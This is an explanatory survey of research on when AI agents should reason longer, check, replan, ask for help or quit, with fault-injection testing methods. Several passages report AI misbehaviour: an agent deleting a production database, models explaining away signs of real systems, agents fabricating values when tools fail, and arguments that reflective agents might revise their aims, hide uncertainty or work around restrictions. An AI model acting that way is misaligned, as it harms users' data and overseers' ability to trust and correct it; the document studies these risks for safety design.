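A router must also predict both models' errors from the request alone. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues that the input gives only limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need, so it adjusts the amount while the model reasons. For an agent, the difficulty may appear only after several actions, so a router that chooses once at the start can't respond to an unexpected result such as 40,000 changed rows.

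Commercial developers have combined these arrangements. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a quick model and a reasoning model, but users could also ask for more thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let developers turn on extended thinking and set a maximum number of tokens for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept a low, medium or high effort level. These settings let users act on what they know about the stakes, but they usually cover a whole request or task, so a user who chooses low effort because 99 of 100 steps are routine also gets low effort on the unusual step.

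#### The model itself

A model that decides for itself when to check can respond at every step, but it may not take the stakes into account. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven reasoning models spent more tokens on questions that were worth more points. The models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions, each with a single token budget, and their goal was to score as many points as possible.

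The models put hardly any more effort into questions worth more points. When questions had random values from 1 to 15 points, the correlation between value and effort was 0.00 for 5 questions, 0.04 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. A question's place in the exam mattered more, with later questions getting fewer tokens (a correlation of −0.48 for 20 questions). Harder questions did get more tokens, but this effect shrank from 0.33 to 0.11 as exams got longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep working once they've started a hard question, rather than deciding in advance that it deserves more work. Asking the models to plan their budget spread the effort more evenly but didn't lead them to favor questions worth more points.

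Five of the seven models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better. Exam points are also artificial stakes, and a model might react more to "this deletes customer records" than to "15 points". Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a model will apply the *L* in the rule unprompted. A program outside the model can apply it instead, for example by requiring a check before every payment.

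### Training a model to choose

Developers can also build the cost rule into a model's training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, taught two small DeepSeek models to choose between thinking first and answering directly. The model's first token settles the choice, because it either closes the thinking section at once or begins to fill it. The reward works like this:

1. Before training, the original model answers each math problem 16 times, and its average accuracy becomes the baseline.
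2. During training, the new model answers each problem 16 times. The researchers force it to think in half of these attempts and to skip thinking in the other half, since a model that always thinks would never discover that skipping can work.
3. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0.
4. An answer without thinking earns a bonus *δ*, which was 0.05 in the main experiment.
5. The researchers subtract the baseline. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

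Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time when it answers directly and 93 percent when it thinks. With a bonus *δ* of 0.05 for answering directly, direct answers earn an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for thinking, so the model learns to skip thinking. If direct answers are right only 70 percent of the time, they earn 0.75 and the model learns to think. It should therefore think when thinking improves accuracy by more than *δ*. This is the cost rule with *δ* in place of *c*/*L*, so a bonus of 0.05 weights a wrong answer 20 times as heavily as a round of thinking.

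The bonus is the same for every problem, so it doesn't train the model to think harder about a deletion than about a report. It is also the same whether thinking would take 500 tokens or 10,000, so it doesn't reflect how much compute the thinking would use.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results in percent. The first three tests are math, like the training problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 other subjects.

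| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always thinking | 87.9 | 90.2 | 53.5 | 63.4 |
| Original model, never thinking | 85.1 | 80.6 | 24.2 | 51.2 |
| Trained model | 91.0 | 92.0 | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| Answers without thinking | 99.6 | 76.6 | 6.3 | 16.4 |

On the math tests, the trained model thought more often as the problems got harder, and its answers were 40 percent shorter on average. Better choices about when to think can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. Training must also have improved the model's direct answers, because on GSM8K it almost never thought, yet it scored six points higher than the original model did without thinking.

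Changing the bonus, *δ*, changes the balance between accuracy and answer length. In the smaller model, a bonus of zero raised average accuracy by 5.5 points and shortened answers by 33 percent. A bonus of 0.1 shortened them by 65 percent but lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, have the model choose between a short answer and long reasoning, using a special token for each. They train this choice separately from the accuracy of the answer, which they say keeps the model from settling on one mode for everything. Their model used long reasoning 50 to 90 percent less often on several math tests. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) first trains the model on paired examples with and without thinking, so that it will sometimes try skipping the thinking.

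#### Do these choices carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

The MMLU column in the table is encouraging. The model skipped thinking on only 16 percent of these unfamiliar questions, which was sensible because never thinking would have lowered the original model's score by 12 points. It still shortened its answers by 32 percent without losing accuracy.

Related methods also transfer to tasks outside their training. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly about math, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 16.0 to 25.4 percent. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports shorter reasoning and higher accuracy on knowledge and programming tests after training on math. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trained a component to choose how a model generates its answers, and the component remained competitive on programming contests, which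 were not in its training.

These results show that a model can save tokens on new kinds of exam questions without losing accuracy on average. It could do this by thinking a little less about everything, so we can't tell from the averages whether it thought about the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The tests also leave out actions with lasting consequences. AdaptThink's model chooses whether to think with its first token, so it has only one pass to notice that a problem is hard, and it may answer a hard problem without thinking because the problem looks routine.

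### Agents that learn when to plan again

An agent that already has a plan must choose whether to keep following it or make a new one. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) define the benefit of planning as the expected future reward under a new plan minus that under the old one. This benefit tends to grow as the old plan gets out of date, and can jump after a surprising observation.

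They weigh this benefit against three drawbacks: token use, delay and instability. An agent that keeps making mediocre plans keeps changing direction, so more planning can make it perform worse even if computation is free.

Their first experiment used Llama-3.3-70B without extra training in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In a second game, where agents search a network they can only partly see, the agent that always planned doubled back the most.

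When told to plan "only when necessary", the model often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then played the game itself, choosing at each step whether to write a new plan, and learned from its score.

| Training of the 8-billion model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
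|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

With both stages, the small model slightly outscored the large one and wrote 85 percent fewer tokens. With practice alone, planning hurt the model's performance, so it first needed examples of useful plans. Penalties for frequent planning also required care, because in early trials they often made agents stop planning altogether.

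A language model judged that the fully trained agent completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 percent for a good reason, such as a new threat. The agent neither finished the remaining 39 percent or so in that time nor had a good reason to drop them. Its timing was therefore better than a fixed habit but far from reliable.

Newer models may need less training for this. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an explicit step in which the agent decides what work is worth doing next. The step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks.

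### Checks that don't wait for a trigger

All of these methods escalate only when a signal or learned choice triggers it, so they can't help when nothing does. A designer can catch some of the cases they miss by also running checks every *k* steps or at random.

A fixed schedule limits how long an error can continue. With a check after every tenth step, an error lasts at most nine more steps and 4.5 on average. If the agent checks with a probability of 10 percent after each step, the average rises to nine steps and there is no upper limit. But random checks will eventually catch an error that a fixed schedule could miss every time, such as one that occurs in every tenth record and is gone by the time the scheduled check runs.

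The best interval depends on how often errors slip past the trigger. Suppose an unnoticed error begins with probability *h* at each step and costs *w* for every step it continues. If errors are rare, checking every *k* steps costs about *c*/*k* + *hwk*/2 per step. The first term is the cost of the checks and the second is the damage done before the next check. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c* / *hw*).

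If a check adds 2 units of loss, one step in 1,000 starts an unnoticed error, and each further step until the next check adds 10 units, the agent should check every 20 steps to minimize its average loss. If such errors are four times as common, it should check every 10 steps.

Random checks also show how often the trigger fails. An operator who investigates only alarms learns about false alarms but not about misses. In the worked example, checking a random 2 percent of the unflagged inputs would take about 188 checks and find about two errors. At *L* = 100, each of these checks costs 2 and prevents only 0.05 of expected loss, so its main benefit is information. Finding the ten unusual inputs that the detector missed would require a much larger sample.

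There is little direct evidence on scheduled checks as a backup for triggers. Paglieri and colleagues showed that planning every four steps can beat both planning at every step and never planning, but they didn't combine the schedule with a trigger. Random requests for help worked well in CoinRun, where reaching the wrong place did no lasting harm. A schedule based on steps gives much less protection against a single irreversible action, which can happen between two checks. The designer can instead require a check before every deletion or payment, however confident the agent is.

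## What the agent does after a trigger fires

A trigger only interrupts the fast path, and the agent's next step depends on what it lacks. If a statement changes 40,000 rows instead of 200 because a filter is missing, the agent can find the fault by rereading the statement carefully. If the number is high because the company merged its branches last month, the agent can't learn that from the statement and needs to run a query or ask someone. And if some of the customers turn out to have open contracts, someone has to decide whether the manager's request covers them.

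| What is missing | What can supply it | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (the agent has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows) | Longer reasoning, search or a stronger model | Replay the maintenance log to find the live server |
| A fact | A tool check, or a question to whoever knows | Look up what the *closed* column records |
| The goal, or permission to act | A person with the authority to decide | Ask whether customers with open contracts count |

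If an agent lacks a fact or a goal it needs, reasoning harder won't reduce its chance of error, so under the cost rule the check isn't worth making. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered counters and now finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase is bad, good or unimportant, so thinking more about that training won't help.

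### Reasoning about a question that has no answer

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when a question lacks a fact needed to answer it. It defines a question as missing a premise if the question has exactly one valid answer with the premise but not without it. For example, nobody can say how far a runner goes in nine sprints without knowing the length of a sprint.

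They removed one number from each of 582 school word problems in GSM8K and one premise from each of 58 competition problems. They also paired 300 elementary problems with questions that belonged to other problems, and generated 50 formulas with undefined variables. A model *abstained* if it pointed out the gap and then either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. These are the results for GSM8K:

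| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The last four models, all reasoning models, wrote two to four times as much when the premise was missing, and all except o1 abstained less often than the ordinary models. The two Qwen models come closest to a fair comparison because they have the same origin. The one trained on reasoning wrote ten times as much as the other about the incomplete questions and abstained about half as often.

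But o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so long reasoning doesn't by itself prevent a model from abstaining. The ordinary models also did poorly, answering about half of the unanswerable questions. On the competition problems, the best model abstained only 38.5 percent of the time. A model may have to do a lot of mathematics on these problems before it can tell that something is missing, so an agent may need to reason before asking.

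In many cases the reasoning models noticed the gap early. They then reread the question, doubted themselves and guessed at what the user meant, without concluding firmly that it had no answer. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. Benchmark questions nearly always have an answer, which may have taught these models to keep looking for one. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so current rates could be very different. The failure still suggests having the agent name any fact it lacks and stop reasoning if it can't look the fact up.

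### AESOP and the problem of waiting for a slow answer

Even the right response takes time, and the world may not wait. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system around this problem. AESOP is a monitor and controller for robots such as delivery drones. It works like this:

1. Before the flight, AESOP stores numerical representations (embeddings) of ordinary observations. During the flight, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small model turns the list into an embedding. The alarm goes off if this is less like the stored ones than 95 percent of ordinary observations are.
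2. Meanwhile, the controller keeps planning several routes at once. One leads to the goal, and the others lead to *recovery regions* where the drone can safely remain, such as an open field. All the routes start with the same move, so that making it never rules out every recovery.
3. The recovery routes also have to coincide for the next *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the slow judge may need. When the alarm goes off, the drone follows this shared stretch.
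4. The slow judge, a large language model, receives a description of the scene that caused the alarm and a list of the recoveries still available. It either tells the drone to continue or picks a recovery.

Because the recovery routes separate only after *K* steps, every option on the judge's list is still available when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that if such a set of routes exists at the start, the drone always has at least one recovery available, stays within its physical limits, and reaches the region the judge picks within a fixed time after the alarm. The proof assumes that the controller has an accurate model of the drone's motion and that the judge answers within *K* steps. In practice, the drone slows down and descends after an alarm because this keeps more options available.

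The second stage is much slower than the first. On a small onboard computer, the embedding took 0.028 seconds and object detection another 0.025. Querying GPT-4 with a chain of thought took 18.88 seconds on average. A drone flying at 2.5 meters per second, its average speed in one simulated flight, would cover about 47 meters in that time.

The delay did improve accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested several judges on unusual scenes for an air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless. For example, the taxi should divert for a nearby fighter jet but not for an airliner on a known flight path.

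| Judge | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms on harmless scenes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5, answering at once | 97% | 54% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | 82% | 28% | 0.77 |

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always got the drone to the region the judge had picked, because it kept recovery routes available until the judge answered. A planner that kept routes available but ignored the judge's delay succeeded in 23 percent of cases, and one that looked for a route only after it detected danger succeeded in 15 percent.

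The judge may have picked the wrong region, so the 100 percent recovery rate doesn't mean that the drone always did the right thing. The simulation also used a four-second plan and allowed the judge only 1.5 seconds of it to answer. GPT-4 with a chain of thought, which was 90 percent accurate as a judge, took more than twelve times that long in the timing test. No experiment combined that accuracy with the perfect recovery rate.

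On a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and it took about three seconds to respond. The drone diverted when another drone was on its landing box, and went to a holding zone when the alternative box was occupied too. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the judge correctly let the landing continue. These flights were demonstrations and give no success rate.

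### Thinking before the alarm

An agent can avoid the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that takes this approach. During normal operation, a vision-language model occasionally picks out places where the robot could retreat, such as empty flat roofs. A language model also lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a monitor raises an alarm, an ordinary planner finds a path to one of the saved places.

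To keep that path safe, FORTRESS uses embeddings to compare a description of each spot along it with the list of dangers. A spot counts as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the dangers than ordinary safe descriptions are. The system can therefore accept a ladder but avoid a person on a ladder, even though neither "person" nor "ladder" suggests danger on its own.

Ganai and colleagues compared this check with asking a reasoning model about each description on the spot. The table shows each method's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe descriptions and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

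| Method | Boat | Car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings from Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Embeddings from OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The claim that FORTRESS is more accurate than the slow models holds for the best embedding model in each column, but the best model differs from column to column. A designer who had to choose one beforehand would do best with Voyage AI's, which averages 0.86 against o3-mini's 0.84. The main advantage of preparation is therefore speed, and it helps only with dangers that resemble something on the list.

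### Pausing a software agent

AESOP and FORTRESS control robots, but the same reasoning suggests that a software agent should pause in a state that it or someone else can undo, and that it should keep the evidence that made it stop while it waits.

A database transaction that the agent hasn't yet committed works much like a recovery region. But an open transaction may lock the affected rows and make other users wait. The agent therefore needs a time limit and a default action if no answer comes, in this case canceling the transaction. For robots, Sinha and colleagues leave open whether a program can choose the fallback if the judge takes too long.

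Many actions have no such protection. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database did it with one call, so the only safe time to pause was before sending it. In that position, an agent can look for a step that makes sense whatever answer it gets, just as AESOP's recovery routes share their first stretch. For example, copying the storage volume to a separate place is useful whether or not the deletion turns out to be right.

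Stopping can also be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Plaut suggests that agents act cautiously until help arrives, by waiting or following a fallback the designer knows is safe. He also distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. Sending a wrong invoice is irreversible, but a correction may repair the damage. A designer with limited time should protect against irreparable errors first.

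The agent should save the evidence because whoever takes over has to judge the original problem. AESOP gives its judge the observation that set off the alarm rather than a newer camera image. Likewise, the database agent should save its statement, its forecast, the reported count and a sample of the changed rows. It must do so before canceling the transaction, because canceling restores the old values and removes the best clue to what went wrong.

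The saved record should contain the raw output as well as the agent's explanation. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models noticed signs that they had reached real systems but explained them away. A reviewer who saw only the explanation would probably accept it more readily than one who also saw the signs.

### Replanning

Once the agent knows what went wrong, it has to decide how much of its plan to keep. This depends partly on how many assumptions the plan contained. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as their observations allow, with agents that fill gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. The tasks were finding a coin in a building with unknown connections between rooms and moving household objects.

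Both kinds of agent solved about the same share of tasks. The cautious ones had far fewer failed attempts but usually called the language model more often. Given accurate statistics about the layout, the coin-finding agents that planned ahead needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious ones. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed much more often.

A failed attempt did little harm here because the simulator rejected the impossible action and the agent planned again from where it was. But a production database may carry out a wrong action. The study therefore recommends long plans for familiar, low-stakes work and short ones for unfamiliar, high-stakes work.

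The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. When told that one room was usually west of another, they tended to plan as if it always was. This makes replanning harder, because an agent that no longer separates its assumptions from its observations can't tell which part of the plan to doubt. A written list of assumptions would help. If the database agent has noted "assumed: branches unchanged since January", it has an obvious assumption to check first when the count comes back as 40,000.

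Sometimes repairing the plan won't help because the problem is the approach itself. *Stepping back* means dropping that approach and choosing another way to serve the same purpose. Suppose the database agent needs to find the closed branch's customers and mark them inactive to do what the manager asked. If its query keeps failing, it should look for the customers some other way. If the branch doesn't appear in any table, it should question the task itself.

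An agent that never steps back will pursue its first idea until its budget runs out, but stepping back after every action would use up the budget on comparing ideas. Ideally, the agent would step back exactly when doing so would change what it does next. It can't know when that is without reconsidering, so it has to rely on signs such as repeated failure.

### Could stepping back unsettle an agent's aims?

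Some alignment researchers worry that an agent that learns to reconsider its plans will also reconsider the aims behind them. They argue that agents need to reconsider their plans to complete long tasks. Because this skill is useful in almost every kind of work and at every level of a plan, they expect training to make it very general. The agent might then apply it to its highest-level aims, including "do what the users ask". If the agent behaves well only because it has never examined those aims closely, examining them could change its behavior.

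People are a counterexample. They give up on a stuck drawer or a failed proof within minutes, but may follow a career for years without asking whether it still serves any purpose. Their skill at reconsidering small things evidently doesn't extend to their largest plans, yet they can still do difficult research. But careers seldom fail outright, so people have few occasions to question them. An agent working on unsolved problems would fail often, and some of those failures would cast doubt on its larger plans too.

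Critics also question the claim that reflection would lead to bad aims. In one version of the claim, the agent would discover conflicts among its values and resolve them in strange ways, but this may attribute too much human psychology to a machine. Agents can develop wrong goals without reflection, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the wall.

A practical compromise would be to train agents to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly and leave mistakes in the high-level plan to people. Such an agent would sometimes get stuck on a bad plan and need a restart. But it might also put more and more effort into getting around this restriction, or become useless for the hardest work.

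The argument so far rests on reasoning about how agents will generalize, with little direct evidence. All four of its steps must also be right. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 41 percent chance, which is still high enough to justify testing it. Meanwhile, a designer can let the agent change its commands and methods freely but require it to raise any doubts about the task with a person, who would have to settle them anyway.

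### Choosing when to ask

Asking takes the other party's time, so an agent also needs a way to decide which doubts are worth a question. Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark for this decision called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule determines whether the agent or an expert acts. The agent has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with the expert. It is then tested on unfamiliar tasks, where it can call on the expert but can't see how the expert makes decisions.

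The score is the task reward minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. The penalty is *α* times the expert's average reward per step, where *α* runs from 0 to 1. If the expert usually earns 10 points in 50 steps, that average is 0.2, and with *α* = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 per expert step. With *α* = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues combine the scores for several values of *α* because users differ in how much they mind being asked.

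Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 rules. They attribute the gap described earlier, between these rules and a reference rule trained on the test conditions, to the rules' simple form and not to the procedure for choosing among them. They trained the reference rule by machine because people are bad at judging when an AI agent needs help, which is also a reason not to rely on a supervisor to step in unasked.

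The charge is the same for ten separate one-step requests as for one ten-step handover. This suits an expert program better than a person, who might have to interrupt other work ten times. An agent that works with people should therefore group its questions when it can do so safely.

#### KnowNo: asking when several actions remain plausible

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. The model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold set by conformal calibration. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

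The designer sets the threshold using past cases in which the right action is known. Suppose the designer of the database agent has 200 such cases and wants the agent to keep the right action at least 90 percent of the time. The score for each case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, and the cutoff is the 181st smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.8, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives *closed* 0.55 and *ended* 0.45, the agent keeps both and asks. When the model gives them 0.93 and 0.05, the agent keeps only *closed* and runs the update.

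If the person always picks the right action when it is among those kept, the agent can go wrong only when the right action was left out, which happens at most 10 percent of the time. That limit applies to a single decision. If ten independent decisions each have a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent, so here too a designer has to calibrate on whole tasks.

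Like any conformal guarantee, this one requires new requests to resemble the earlier ones. KnowNo is good at finding cases where the model is uncertain which action to take. But when the model is confident in the wrong reading, as in the support-ticket example, only one action passes the threshold and the agent doesn't ask for help.

#### What to ask, and whom

*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) combines a check for unfamiliar inputs with a check for disagreement. A robot arm learned to put pens and markers in a cup, using different movements for each. When it encounters a pencil, a similarity check flags the image as unfamiliar, and the robot asks an expert what the object corresponds to. The expert might reply that pencils correspond to pens.

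The robot then looks up similar moments from its training and groups the movements it would make in them. If the movements still fall into different groups, it shows the expert what it found and asks for a better description. It acts once most of the movements agree. The expert's answer gives the robot the fact it lacks and lets it reuse a skill it already has, so the expert doesn't have to demonstrate a new one.

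The right party to ask may also be another program. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs from systems in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. They sorted the errors in these handoffs into four types:

- In 36.8 percent, the message contained a wrong result that later agents took as true.
- In 29.1 percent, it left out something the next agent needed.
- In 27.3 percent, the agents used a name or reference to mean different things.
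- In 6.8 percent, the work went to an agent that wasn't suited to it.

Lin and colleagues trained a module called AgentAsk to read each message and decide whether to ask about it, whom to ask and what to say. In training, the module earned a point when a question settled the matter and lost one when it had to ask again. The module improved accuracy by up to 4.69 percent on five benchmarks and added less than 10 percent to time and cost. It can recover a branch filter that one agent failed to pass on, but it can't recover what the manager wanted if none of the agents has that information.

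### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's public API and its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic JS. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption that MarketNews reposted.

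Claude also asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. The same summary gives the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
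| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Claude's reasons for stopping mostly concern preferences, facts and goals, which it couldn't have learned by reasoning longer. This is better evidence that a model suits its response to the information it lacks than the missing-premise tests gave for earlier models. However, it comes from the company that makes Claude.

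The figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Some of its questions may have been unnecessary, and nobody counted the turns in which it should have asked but neither side stopped the work. The interruptions suggest that Claude sometimes failed to ask when it should have. If 32 percent of interruptions on the most complex goals also added missing context, this happened in about 2.3 percent of turns on those goals. Claude could have asked for the information first in some of those turns.

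### Letting an agent quit

If nobody is available to answer, or the agent can't tell whom to ask, it can abandon the task. In the experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues described earlier, telling agents when to quit made them safer and hardly less helpful. Plaut, who worked on the experiment, adds that the commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gained the most safety (0.64 points on average, against 0.40 for all models), though some of them lost more helpfulness.

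Two of the four conditions for quitting were about possible harm, and the other two were about missing information on the task or the situation. When information is missing and someone is available, the agent should ask, which might preserve more of its usefulness than quitting. Otherwise, quitting before the first action is usually safest. An agent that quits partway through a task still has to leave things in a state that others can work with.

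An agent that always declines unfamiliar work never finds out whether it could have done it. In a 2026 mathematical model by Plaut and Liaw, declining always earns zero and gives the agent no information, while acting may earn a reward or cause a large loss. Their algorithm acts in situations close to familiar ones and gradually moves outward, but stops acting wherever the results are bad. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero over time, without help from a mentor.

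The proof requires the consequences of acting to change gradually as situations become less familiar. A database agent can't rely on this, because updating an ordinary table may look almost the same to it as updating one that triggers payments.

### When nobody has time to answer

The main objection to agents that ask is that people can't answer every request. In the worked example for the cost rule, the detector flagged 585 of 10,000 inputs, and the agent would have been wrong on only 50 of those. At two minutes each, answering all 585 requests would take 19.5 hours.

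A second stage like AESOP's judge could reduce the load. If a slow model flagged 89 percent of the real errors and 10 percent of the false alarms, as GPT-4 did with the air taxi's scenes, people would get about 98 questions and need a little over three hours. They would also miss five or six errors that they would have seen without the second stage. Those rates come from a different task, so an operator would have to measure them again for its own.

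People seem to check less as they get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code approve each step, while experienced ones let it run and step in when something goes wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of tool calls for simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 percent for complex ones.

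Plaut replies that asking is meant to make supervision practical. If agents call for help only when they need it, one person can supervise many of them, whereas checking every action takes at least one person per agent and may still be too slow. He concedes that this stops working when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them. Because companies may do so anyway, he also studies how agents can be cautious without help.

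Asking a supervisor is reasonable in surgery or payments, where preventing an error is worth far more than the supervisor's time. By the same comparison, an agent that handles thousands of minor requests would take most doubtful actions without asking, and the operator would have to accept some errors.

Plaut also considers the objection that an agent with bad aims would simply not ask. He agrees that such an agent would probably hide its uncertainty, but says his approach is for training agents, not for catching bad ones after deployment. It aims to make an agent unsure of its true objective, so that asking helps it do better by its own standards. If that training fails, the operator can't rely on the agent's requests for help and has to depend on checks the agent doesn't control.

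## Testing whether an agent escalates when it should

Usage figures like Anthropic's can't show how often an agent should have stopped to ask. A tester can find out by causing a problem on purpose, because the tester then knows at which step the agent had reason to stop. Engineers call this *fault injection* and have long used it on computer systems and online services. The tester can also read what a language-model agent wrote about the fault, which helps distinguish an agent that missed the fault from one that noticed it but couldn't fix it.

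### One surprise and a matched run without it

A test of the database agent could go like this:

1. State the normal conditions: the task, the tools and the usual results. Here the agent has to mark a closed branch's 200 customers as inactive. Drop any task the agent can't complete when everything works.
2. Run the task several times without a fault.
3. Run it again from the same starting state with one change at a known point. The database changes 200 rows as it should but reports 40,000.
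4. Check the log to make sure the false count reached the agent.
5. Record four things separately: whether the agent saw the count, whether it mentioned that something was wrong, whether it changed course, and whether it succeeded. Success includes telling the manager the right number.
6. Compare these records with those from the runs without a fault.

AgentCheck, a testing tool described in *AgentCheck* (2026), carries out the third step by holding every tool response constant except one.

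The second step needs more than one run because the same agent's results vary between runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. After a timeout, the figure was 59.6 percent. A tester who expected perfect agreement would blame the timeout for the mismatch in about 40 percent of runs, when it may have had no effect.

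The fourth step matters because planned faults often don't happen. In 226 of Kraishan's 1,536 fault trials, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so Kraishan left these trials out.

### Ways to create a surprise

| Kind | Example | What the agent has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | A timeout, a locked database or a denied permission | An error message |
| Altered interface | A renamed parameter or a missing tool | An error message |
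| Silently wrong tool | Half the rows of a table, or "success" for a change that never happened | A result that doesn't fit other facts |
| Contradictory documents | A return flight dated before the outbound flight | A conflict between two things it has read |
| Planted evidence | A file that contains the solution | Something useful that it wasn't looking for |

The tester also chooses how long the fault lasts. If it goes away after one call, the agent only has to try again. If it stays, the agent has to find another way or report that it can't finish.

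### Error messages and quiet faults

Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks from a public benchmark of tool use, including file management, travel booking and stock trading. Each fault trial contained one fault that happened once. The quiet fault changed a returned value without changing its form, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20 to 60 percent. Another language model wasn't told whether a trial contained a fault, and judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

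| Fault | Treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents nearly always reacted to an error message but often missed a wrong value. A test also needs fault-free runs, because agents complained about 26.8 percent of results that were fine (first row), so a wrong value raised the complaint rate by only 32 points. Some of the misses may have been unavoidable, since a fuel reading that is off by 30 percent can still look ordinary.

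Wrong values look harmless in the last column, but it only covers the state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, that state doesn't change, so the column doesn't capture the error.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answer instead. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and injected nine kinds of fault. An answer counted as an honest failure if it gave no result or said that the data was unavailable, and as a fabrication if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. These are the results for four of the faults:

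| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
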